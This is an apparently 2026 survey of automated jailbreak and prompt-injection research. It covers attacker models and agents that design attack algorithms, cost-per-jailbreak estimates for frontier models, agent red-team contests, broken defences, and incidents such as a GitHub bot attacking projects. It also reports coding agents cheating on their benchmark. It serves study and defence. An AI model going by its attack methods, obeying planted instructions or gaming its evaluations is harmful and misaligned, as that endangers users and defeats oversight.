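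Hagendorff and colleagues ran two control experiments. In the first, they put the 70 requests to the targets directly. The targets rarely complied, and even the weakest, DeepSeek-V3, gave a top-scoring reply to only about 4% of the requests, so the attackers' conversations made a large difference. In the second, DeepSeek-V3 replaced the reasoning model as the attacker, and only four of 900 replies earned the top score. The researchers conclude that reasoning is essential for a high success rate. That conclusion is too strong, because they tested only one substitute model on a sample of goals and, as they note, X-Teaming planned its attacks with an ordinary LLM. Qwen3's failure also shows that reasoning is not enough. The results better support the view that reasoning can replace much of the software that a weaker attacker needs.

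The attacking models also invented little. Their attacks apparently failed when the system prompt only ordered them to jailbreak the target, without advice on how. Their persuasion, mostly flattery and claims of an educational or hypothetical purpose, largely followed the researchers' suggestions. The study automated the use of known tactics across a conversation. That still matters for the trade in exploits, because a buyer with a good system prompt would not need to know how to apply the tactics.

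Claude Sonnet 4 did well against Hagendorff and colleagues' attackers, but a different pipeline, EvoSynth, broke its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 85.5% of HarmBench requests. The two studies used different requests and judges, so comparing their figures can't establish whether the newer model was weaker. But a model that resists persuasion in one conversation may still fail against an attacker that keeps revising its attack. EvoSynth could send up to 180 queries and rewrite its attack after each failure, while each of Hagendorff and colleagues' attackers had a single ten-turn conversation.

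Researchers have also trained models specifically to attack other models, instead of prompting general ones. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* reports that Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, rewarding the attacker for producing the desired behaviour in the target. Some attackers with only a billion parameters could jailbreak much larger models. An attacker that small can run on ordinary hardware, where no provider can monitor it.

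### Agents that write attack algorithms

Unlike the pipelines described so far, which search for attacks, Panfilov and colleagues' Claudini pipeline searches for better methods of finding them. The researchers gave coding agents, which are LLMs that can write and run software, the code and results of more than 30 existing methods in the GCG family and told them to produce a better one. An agent read the earlier results, proposed a new algorithm, coded it, ran it on a computing cluster and used the score to plan the next version. The score was the loss defined above, so here too the agent could see small improvements. People stepped in if it got stuck or started to cheat.

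One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that companies can use as a filter with their own safety policy. An attacker who gets a message past the filter still has to get the main model to comply. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested the algorithms on 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

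The ICML conference website has two abstracts for this work, with different results. The current abstract of *Claudini* reports a success rate of up to 80% against the filter, compared with less than 50% for existing methods. An earlier abstract by Panfilov and colleagues reports 40% and at most 10%, respectively. The current figures are the better ones to cite, though both versions show a lead of at least 30 percentage points over existing methods.

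In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the new algorithms would work on a problem they were not designed for. The agents had developed them on three small models by trying to make each model output ten random tokens. Random text has no meaning to exploit, so only a better search algorithm would improve the score. The researchers then used the algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. In each of 50 tests, the user gave the model a legitimate instruction, and the attack tried to make it output the word "Hacked" instead.

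The best algorithms from Claude Opus 4.6 and from Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automatic tuning. The best existing method reached only 56% in the earlier version of the study, so the agents' lead shrank from 44 points to 18 as the comparison got tougher. The result is still striking because the agents never worked on Meta-SecAlign or on prompt injection. However, the test only required the model to print one harmless word, which is much easier than making it carry out a complicated theft. It shows only that an attacker could override the user's instruction.

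Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamental algorithmic novelty in what the agents produced. The agents mostly combined parts of published methods and adjusted their settings, adding a few tricks of their own for escaping dead ends. The researchers argue that their results are a lower bound on what such agents can do, since a better set-up would let an agent inspect a failing attack instead of waiting for its final score. That is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. It does show that methods human researchers had already published could still be improved a good deal.

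The agents also overfit and cheated. After about 95 versions, Claude ran out of real improvements against the filter and began searching for lucky random starting points, starting each run from the previous run's best suffix and exceeding the permitted length. The loss on the training request fell to almost zero, but these versions did not do well on new requests. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, found within eight attempts that it could put the desired output into the input and let the model repeat it. The researchers excluded that version from the main comparison. In another run, Codex found Claude's work on the same computers and tried to build on it, so the researchers stopped the run and went back to an earlier point.

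Averaged over five models, Claude's two best legitimate algorithms had a loss of 1.85 on new random targets, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method from the literature. On Llama 2 7B, however, they scored 4.17 and 4.49, worse than a tuned version of plain GCG at 3.05, even though Llama 2 was one of the three models used to develop Claude's algorithms.

All of these algorithms need the target's gradients, so nobody can run them directly against a hosted Claude or GPT model. Panfilov and colleagues cite this in arguing that the potential for serious misuse is limited. A company that uses an open-weight filter is more exposed, because attackers can download the same filter and practise on it indefinitely without the company seeing any requests.

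### The testing toolkits

Free software implements much of this loop, and companies use it to test their own products. Nvidia's garak works like a vulnerability scanner. It sends the target a large library of prepared prompts and runs detectors over the replies, so most of its attacks are static. Microsoft's PyRIT provides components for dynamic attacks, including attacker models, judges and ready-made conversational methods such as Crescendo. Promptfoo, from a company of the same name, generates attacks suited to a developer's application and reports which ones worked.

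Promptfoo's makers also catalogue published attacks, much as security companies catalogue software flaws. The entry *Autonomous LLMs Jailbreak Models* covers Hagendorff and colleagues' study and lists 14 models as evaluated, but one of them, GPT-4.1, served only as a judge.

PyRIT and similar toolkits are limited because they mostly run an attack as a fixed script. AJAR, a 2026 framework by Dou and Yang at Southeast University in Nanjing, puts the attack methods behind a common interface and lets an LLM agent choose each step. The agent can also undo a failed exchange so that it is no longer in the target's context, which helps because a refusal left in the conversation makes further refusals more likely.

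Dou and Yang tested AJAR on 200 HarmBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B. The X-Teaming attack succeeded on 76% of them under AJAR, compared with 65% in its original form. The AJAR version succeeded on 47 requests where the original failed, and had undone at least one exchange in 36 of these. The original succeeded on 25 where the AJAR version failed. The evidence that AJAR improves on PyRIT was weaker. The Crescendo attack succeeded on 91% of requests with AJAR and 87.5% with PyRIT. It succeeded only with AJAR on 22 requests and only with PyRIT on 15. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three.

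Dou and Yang then gave the target simulated tools, as an agent would have. Crescendo's success rate fell from 91% to 78% and X-Teaming's from 76% to 55.5%, but ActorAttack's, which builds its questions around invented roles, rose from 51% to 56%. Dou and Yang suggest that tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up that Crescendo and X-Teaming rely on. These results come from only one small model, but they are a reason not to assume that results from chatbots apply to agents.

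It is much less clear whether criminals use these toolkits. Dou and Yang acknowledge that software like theirs could help attackers, but none of the studies discussed here traces a sale or a crime to one of the four toolkits. Such a link would be hard to establish because a jailbreak on sale carries no record of the software that found it, and a criminal running PyRIT may look to a provider much like a company testing its own chatbot. Attackers may not need a toolkit, since Hagendorff and colleagues' set-up required little more than a system prompt and a program to pass messages between two models.

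## What it costs to find a working jailbreak

Even an attack that needs little software uses queries, and each query costs money and gives the provider another chance to notice the attacker. The simplest way to measure the effort per success is to divide the average effort per request by the share of requests on which the attack succeeds. An attacker who makes ten attempts per request and succeeds on half of the requests needs an average of 20 attempts per success.

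### Effort per success

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to test a defence. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to look for signs of manipulation across the whole conversation before each reply. They then attacked the original and trained models with AutoDAN-Turbo, a pipeline that could make up to ten attempts at each request. On the original model, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 90.8% of requests and averaged 3.5 attempts per request, so each success took 3.5 ÷ 0.908, or about 3.9 attempts. On the trained model, it succeeded on 38.3% and averaged 8.0 attempts, or about 20.9 per success. The defence increased the number of attempts per success more than fivefold, although the success rate fell by only a little more than half.

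Miah and colleagues also ran seven attacks that spread a request over a conversation, and the effort per success rose by a factor of between 3.1 and 122. The highest figure comes from an attack called ICON, whose success rate fell from 86.7% to 1.7% of 120 requests. That is only two successes, and a third would have cut the multiplier to roughly 80. The multipliers also can't show which attack takes the least effort, because Miah and colleagues counted effort in conversation turns for some attacks and in attempts or search steps for others.

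### Why a success rate needs a budget

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven attacks by the number of calls they make to the target model. These calls are hard for an attacker to hide or multiply, because providers limit the rate of requests and suspend accounts that send suspicious ones. The paper counts calls to the attacker model separately, since attackers can run that model on their own computers.

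The ranking of the attacks depended on how many calls they could make. TAP, a descendant of PAIR, explores several lines of attack at once and drops the weak ones. Within five calls, it succeeded on 60.5% of 200 HarmBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B. Best-of-N (BoN), which makes random changes to a prompt and keeps trying, succeeded on 43.5%. With 100 calls, BoN reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%.

The table gives averages for six of the attacks over five target models, with a limit of 100 calls per request. The last column is the number of calls per request divided by the success rate.

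| Attack | Requests broken | Target calls per request | Target calls per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 98.7% | 3.9 | 4 |
| BoN | 81.3% | 42.5 | 52 |
| TAP | 70.3% | 40.3 | 57 |
| PAIR | 60.8% | 47.8 | 79 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 61.7% | 51.2 | 83 |
| AutoDAN | 27.7% | 80.4 | 290 |

ReNeLLM appears to need few calls to the target, but it may rewrite a prompt many times with the attacker model before it sends anything. BoN needs no attacker model. The better choice depends on whether the attacker is shorter of accounts or of computing power. Automated search doesn't always beat fixed templates. CodeAttack, a set of eight templates, broke 90.7% of the requests with at most eight calls each, more than any attack in the table except ReNeLLM. Breaking the best-defended models of 2026 probably takes more effort than these results suggest, because the targets were GPT-4o and four open-weight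 models.

The limit on attempts also affects how models compare. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline that puts an invented conversation before a harmful request, using 50 requests from HarmBench. With 100 attempts per request, the open-weight model Qwen3 8B gave a complete or nearly complete harmful answer to every request, and gpt-oss-120B, also open-weight, did so for 90%. With ten attempts, the figures were 100% and 40%. Banning an attacker after ten attempts would therefore help a lot with a model like gpt-oss-120B but not with one like Qwen3 8B.

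The attacker can also do most of the searching on a different model. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues took 40 of the most successful attacks on gpt-oss-120B and sent them unchanged to hosted models. The attacks worked 70% of the time on GPT-5 and 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who develops attacks on gpt-oss-120B first may need to pay for only a few calls to the hosted model.

### FAR.AI's test of four companies' models

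The most detailed dollar estimate comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports results as of July 2026 for the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok.

The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves, while the others add to the request, change its form or follow up on the target's reply. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers tested a sample of 1,500 static attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer, a person who attacks systems to test them, put together the other 500 by hand.

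The researchers wrote 72 harmful requests for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Trying every combination on every request would have taken 1,500 × 360 × 4 = 2.16 million attempts, so they weeded out the failures in three stages:

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 (50%) |
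| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

A combination that passed the last stage counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The first stage rejects few effective jailbreaks. If attempts are independent, a jailbreak that works 75% of the time has only about a 3% chance of failing that stage.

An LLM judge scored each reply on compliance, relevance and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An attack counted as a success only if its reply met the thresholds for all three. Staff then labelled 600 replies by hand and found that the judge wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so the study probably undercounts jailbreaks and overstates their cost.

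These are the universal jailbreaks that worked in at least one domain:

| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Spending per jailbreak in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations worked, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The expert used only the blocks that tend to work, without tuning the combinations to any model or domain. The two methods succeeded on largely the same models and domains, with a correlation of 0.93 across those where anything worked. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively and did not find new ones.

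The security vendor F5 reached a similar ranking with its own tests. Its *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5 first for security in August and Grok 4.5 last.

### The estimates for each domain

The $58 and $278 are what the researchers spent on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks they found. A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, and would get little from a second that is nearly the same. Timm and colleagues therefore made a separate estimate for an attacker who takes the combinations one at a time. He tries each one eight times, drops it if it works fewer than four times, and otherwise tests it up to 103 times in all. He stops at the first that proves universal. The expected costs are:

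| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

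The $14,200 is a lower bound on the cost in cases where the search found nothing. By the statistical rule of three, after *n* failures and no successes, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. After a thousand failures, for example, the rate could still be as high as about one in 333 combinations. The bound is the cost of searching at the highest success rate consistent with the failures.

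This bound would have been about ten times higher if the researchers had tried ten times as many combinations and again found nothing, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol. There may be no jailbreak of this kind in either model. The bound also applies only to a random search through these building blocks, so another method might cost less.

Biology was the only domain where the random search found no working jailbreak on any of the four models. Even without a jailbreak attached, all four providers' systems blocked at least 80% of the biological requests before the model could answer, whereas Google's blocked none of the cyber requests.

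FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports these numbers less carefully. It gives the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain as $24, which appears to be the spending per jailbreak found, while the table has $206. It also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but neither the random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5. Its headline gap of more than a hundredfold seems to compare spending per jailbreak with the $14,200 lower bound from the other method. Using the table's estimates for Grok 4.5, the gap ranges from 69-fold for cyber to 139-fold for chemical weapons, and it could be larger because $14,200 is only a minimum.

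### The cost formula

Timm and colleagues calculate the expected cost by multiplying four quantities, which can be written as:

*Cost* = *c* × [*k* + *s*(*K* − *k*)] × *N* × *D*

Here *c* is the price of one attempt. The expression in square brackets is the average number of attempts per candidate. Every candidate gets *k* screening attempts, and the share *s* that passes screening gets *K* attempts in total. *N* is the average number of candidates the attacker tests for each success.

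*D* corrects for near-duplicates, which the researchers identify by the building blocks that working combinations share. If all the working combinations are different, *D* is 1. If ten of them amount to the same jailbreak, *D* is 10, because the attacker has only one distinct jailbreak to find.

The researchers set *K* at 103 so that the attacker can tell fairly reliably whether a jailbreak works more than 75% of the time. With that many attempts, a jailbreak that works only 75% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing the test, while one that works 85% of the time has about an 80% chance.

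Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt costs $0.05, one candidate in 100 succeeds, and there are no duplicates. Each candidate gets 8 screening attempts and 5% of candidates get another 95, so the attacker makes 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per candidate on average. Finding one that works takes an average of 100 candidates, or 1,275 attempts, which cost $63.75.

Five cents is a realistic price for one attempt. Random combinations on Grok 4.5 produced 63 jailbreaks at $58 each, or about $3,650 in total. The first stage alone took 40,000 attempts, so each attempt cost at most about nine cents on average.

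Changing one number at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,275 | $64 |
| An attempt costs a tenth as much | 1,275 | $6 |
| The attacker skips screening and tests every candidate 103 times | 10,300 | $515 |
| One candidate in 1,000 succeeds | 12,750 | $638 |
| Duplicates double the search (*D* = 2) | 2,550 | $128 |

An attacker who gets access at a tenth of the price, perhaps by buying a stolen account, pays a tenth as much for the jailbreak. But he still has to send 1,275 harmful requests, each of which gives the provider a chance to catch him. A safeguard that makes successes ten times rarer raises both his cost and the number of chances to catch him tenfold.

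Screening also saves a lot of money in FAR.AI's estimates. Without it, the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 rises to between $719 and $954 in the four domains where jailbreaks turned up, and the cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro to between $1,900 and $6,200. With screening, the typical cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro is $285 at three screening attempts per candidate and $979 at 30. Timm and colleagues varied these and other settings, and Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

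### What the dollar figures leave out

FAR.AI's figures are for an attacker who already has the toolkit. Anyone starting from nothing would also have to collect the building blocks, write software to combine them, and set up a reliable judge. FAR.AI's announcement says a person could find some of the blocks in about fifteen minutes with a search engine, but the rest of the work would take much longer. The formula covers only what the provider charges for each attempt. It leaves out the expert's wages and the cost of replacing banned accounts, which could easily exceed $64 for someone who sends more than a thousand requests about weapons or hacking. FAR.AI says its figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find and are not market prices.

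Other choices in the study make the models look harder to break than they may be. Timm and colleagues left out dynamic attacks because they would have been too expensive to run at this scale, though they acknowledge that such attacks can work best against the strongest models. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* suggests how much a simpler test can miss. When Cisco spread its attacks over a conversation instead of using single messages, its success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% on Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4. A model that withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations could still fail against a pipeline that adjusts its prompts after each refusal.

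Timm and colleagues also ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning settings, which they say generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. Cisco found that the success rate of conversational attacks on an older model, Grok 4.1 Fast, was about 45 percentage points lower with reasoning turned on. An attacker who can choose a lower setting may therefore find a jailbreak for less than FAR.AI estimates.

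### Whether jailbroken answers are worse

A jailbreak that produces wrong answers is poor value, even at a low price. FAR.AI's judge checked replies for relevance and detail, but nobody checked their accuracy.

Researchers disagree about how much jailbreaks worsen a model's answers. *The jailbreak tax* (2025), by Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, showed that a jailbreak can make a model less capable, so that the attacker gets past the refusal but receives a worse answer. *Jailbroken frontier models retain their capabilities* (2026), by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, indicates that this loss disappears as models improve. Timm and colleagues accept the newer result and argue that developers can't rely on bad answers to protect the public. Anthropic's limited testing, however, found a loss with most jailbreaks.

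These findings are compatible if the loss depends on both the model and the jailbreak. The newer study is probably more representative of the strongest models of 2026, but a particular jailbreak could still make the answers worse.

Any loss of quality in the answers raises the real cost of a jailbreak. If only half of the jailbreaks that pass the test give usable answers, the $64 in the example becomes $128, and the attacker must also work out which answers are usable. A hacker can test code by running it, but someone who wants to make a chemical weapon can't test the instructions as easily and could be killed by a mistake in them.

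Incomplete answers have a similar effect. In Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' tests, the Crescendo attack got at least nearly complete answers for 56–78% of requests, depending on the model, but fully detailed answers that a novice could follow for only 8–24%. An attacker who needs full instructions therefore pays several times as much per success as one who can fill in the gaps.

### How long an expert needs

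Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published in December 2025, that the expert time the UK's AISI needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, a 42-fold increase. At an illustrative wage of $100 an hour, the labour cost rises from about $17 to $700. The higher figure exceeds FAR.AI's estimates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in every domain except biology, if the attacker screens each candidate with eight attempts.

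Davies was talking about universal jailbreaks, which he defines as ones that let a user carry out a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. That is a more practical standard than FAR.AI's 75% bar, and AISI's experts could adapt their attacks as they went, so the figures in hours and dollars aren't directly comparable. Still, AISI broke every system it tested, which is a reason to doubt that FAR.AI's zeros mean a model can't be broken.

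Finding a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. These figures predate Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, so they are better evidence of the trend than of how hard it is to find a jailbreak now.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097), and Davies attributes the improvement to companies' engineering work on safeguards. Grok's progress was uneven. The expert combinations in FAR.AI's study included ten universal jailbreaks for biology that worked on Grok 4.3, and none of them worked on Grok 4.5. But in each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. The later Grok 4.7 High may be much better defended, since it ranks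 third for security in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, two places above Claude Opus 5.

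## Automated attacks on applications and agents built on models

The cost estimates for jailbreaks assume that the attacker pays for every attempt and risks an account each time. Prompt injection shifts much of that cost to the victim. The attacker plants instructions in an email, a web page or a code repository. The victim's application then fetches the text, and the victim pays for the model to process it. The provider can't ban the attacker, because the requests come from the victim's account.

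One planted text can also reach many victims. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a single malicious page can influence models across many users and systems. The attacker's expected profit is roughly:

*Profit* = *N* × *p* × *V* − *C*

Here *N* is the number of agents that read the text, *p* is the chance that an agent obeys it, *V* is the value of each success to the attacker, and *C* is the cost of writing and planting the text. *C* hardly grows with *N*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a page costs $100 to plant, reaches 10,000 agents and works on one in 200. The attacker gets 50 successes and profits if each is worth more than $2. A jailbreak with the same success rate would need 200 requests per answer on average.

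The formula makes the attack look easier than it is. Agents that run the same model will tend to obey or resist the same text, so it may work on many of them or on none. The attacker also can't usually see whether someone else's agent refuses, and has to develop the text elsewhere. In April 2026, Google said that attackers had long considered injection exotic and difficult, and that hijacked systems often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably. It expects this to change as agents become more capable and attackers automate more of their work.

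### From planted text to unwanted action

An agent is a model connected to tools, such as an email account or a command line, that takes several steps towards a goal by itself. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. An attacker has already sent the user a message that looks like marketing but contains an instruction to mark an email about a deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the assistant opens the inbox, it receives the text of every message, including this instruction. If the model obeys, it uses a tool to mark the email as read and writes an ordinary-looking summary. The user misses the deadline and has no reason to suspect an attack unless he reads a long log of the assistant's actions.

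How much an attacker can gain depends on what the agent can access. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. One injected text can make an agent with all three steal data. Meta advises developers to let an agent have only two of the three unless a person approves its actions. Cutting off external communication prevents theft but not every kind of harm, because the email attack does its damage without sending anything out.

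Software can do most of the work without supervision. It can scan public sites for places where an agent is likely to read a stranger's text, and post the attack text there. An attack pipeline can write and improve that text with the same loop that finds jailbreaks. Judging success is often easier than with jailbreaks, because a simple program can check whether the agent made the desired tool call. The victim's agent then carries out the last step. The hardest part to automate is probably finding out which tools a particular agent has and what data it holds. Dziemian and colleagues say a real attacker would have to learn this separately.

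### Public competitions in attacking agents

Dziemian and colleagues ran a three-week competition, with $40,000 in prizes, to attack agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In each of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in most of them, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

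These percentages count every failed draft as an attempt, so they are lower than the share of scenarios in which participants eventually succeeded. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5, whose rate was 0.5%, in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. However, participants saw the agent's whole conversation before they wrote their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn.

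They also took 2,679 successful attacks and re-ran them on every model. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had broken the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses would probably do best to practise on the one that is hardest to break. This costs more than practising on an open-weight model, which is what Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues did with jailbreaks.

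*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier and larger contest, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Attacks through material that the agent read had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the conversation. The overall average was 12.7%, but only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, so the averages must use a different denominator. They aren't comparable with the rates from the later competition.

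### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed collection of old attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences with attacks that they adapted to each one. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which an LLM rewrites the most promising texts, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Two of the defences mainly target jailbreaks. The table shows how the automated attacks did against eight of the others:

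| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Put a separate filter in front of or behind the model | Over 90% |
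| PIGuard | Also a separate filter | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks, and Meta-SecAlign 2%. The new rates are much higher than those in the competitions partly because Nasr and colleagues measured the share of test cases that a search eventually broke, while Dziemian and colleagues measured the share of all attempts that succeeded.

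The study shows that none of these defences is secure against a determined attacker, but it doesn't show what resources are needed to break one. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power. When they attacked the filters, their search also had access to the filter's confidence in each verdict, which someone attacking a stranger's agent would usually not know. They accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

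People still did better than the automated search, which succeeded 69% of the time on a selected set of scenarios and defences. Together, the human participants broke every one. Software has improved since then, and the algorithms from Panfilov and colleagues' Claudini pipeline broke Meta-SecAlign in every test, though only by using the model's gradients. Google, which has to protect its Workspace customers' email and documents, wrote in April 2026 that injection is not a problem that can be solved once and then left alone.

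### Injections on live websites

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, collected in October 2025, for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases. After checking the matches, partly by hand, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections, which had these aims:

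| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt the model's output | 8,894 |
| Prevent reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or job applicant | 1,521 |
| Steal information | 13 |

Some injections had more than one aim. Many seem to be attempts by website owners to stop bots from copying their pages. In the main collection, site operators wrote about 81% of the injections themselves. The most common one tells the model to return random numbers. People also copy one another's injections, and 54 templates account for 95% of the total.

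Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections, each in four page formats, on 13 models asked to summarise the pages. The models followed the injections in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models that received the page as plain text followed them 8% of the time, probably because that format removes the signs that the text was hidden. In six runs, a model recognised the injection but followed it anyway. The models had no tools, so the test is weak evidence of how an agent would behave. The survey also misses disguised wording, most languages other than English, and sites that show an injection only to AI visitors.

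Google searched the same kind of archive and also found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep bots away. It saw a few attempts to steal data or delete files, but no sign that attackers had adopted the stronger published methods at scale. Malicious pages increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't say how many there were, so the increase may be from a very small base. Only eight pages in a million contain injected prompts, and most of those are harmless, so Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* seems to overstate the problem when it describes the open web as "slowly but surely filling up with" traps for agents.

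Unit 42 looks specifically for malicious sites, and some of what it found was clearly criminal. In December 2025, it reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that contained hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve it. Other pages were designed to trigger payments or destroy data. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such text got an ad past an AI reviewer in actual use. The scam may well have had victims, but there is no evidence that the injection helped.

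### Attacks on coding agents and public code

Coding agents are more attractive targets than models that summarise web pages, because they can run commands and often have access to a developer's passwords and keys. Help Net Security reports that 28 of the 53 agent projects tracked by the security organisation OWASP are coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had 22 published security advisories, second only to the workflow platform n8n, which had 57. An advisory reports a flaw, not an attack, so a project whose developers search hard for flaws may have more advisories.

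The clearest attack with victims came in February 2026. Cline, which makes a coding agent, was using a program built on Claude to sort incoming reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code. According to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*, attackers hijacked this program by putting an injection in the title of a report, and stole a token for publishing Cline's software. They then released an unauthorised version through Cline's normal distribution channel. Over eight hours, it installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on about 4,000 developers' systems.

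Later that month, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked at least seven public projects, including some from Microsoft and Datadog. Sharma (2026) traced the campaign in *hackerbot-claw*, written for StepSecurity, a company that sells protection against such attacks. The account called itself an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, and Sharma accepts this, though the claim is the account's own. It scanned for projects with badly configured automatic checks and sent them changes containing its own code. Sharma writes in one place that the code ran in at least four of the projects, and in another that it ran in at least six.

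Nearly all of this was ordinary hacking. The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used security scanner. The bot stole an access token, and within 19 minutes the attacker was using it to change the project directly. The attacker then deleted years of releases and published a suspicious extension for a code editor.

The bot tried prompt injection on only one of the seven projects, and the attack failed. It replaced the instructions file that Claude Code reads at the start of a job with text telling Claude to alter the project and approve the change. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused and warned the maintainers. The bot tried again with subtler text and got the same result, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost $0.39. Even if Claude had followed the instructions, it could not have changed any files, because the project had not given it the necessary commands. Pillar Security,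 another vendor, reports that a plain-language prompt in the same campaign did make developers' own AI assistants act against them.

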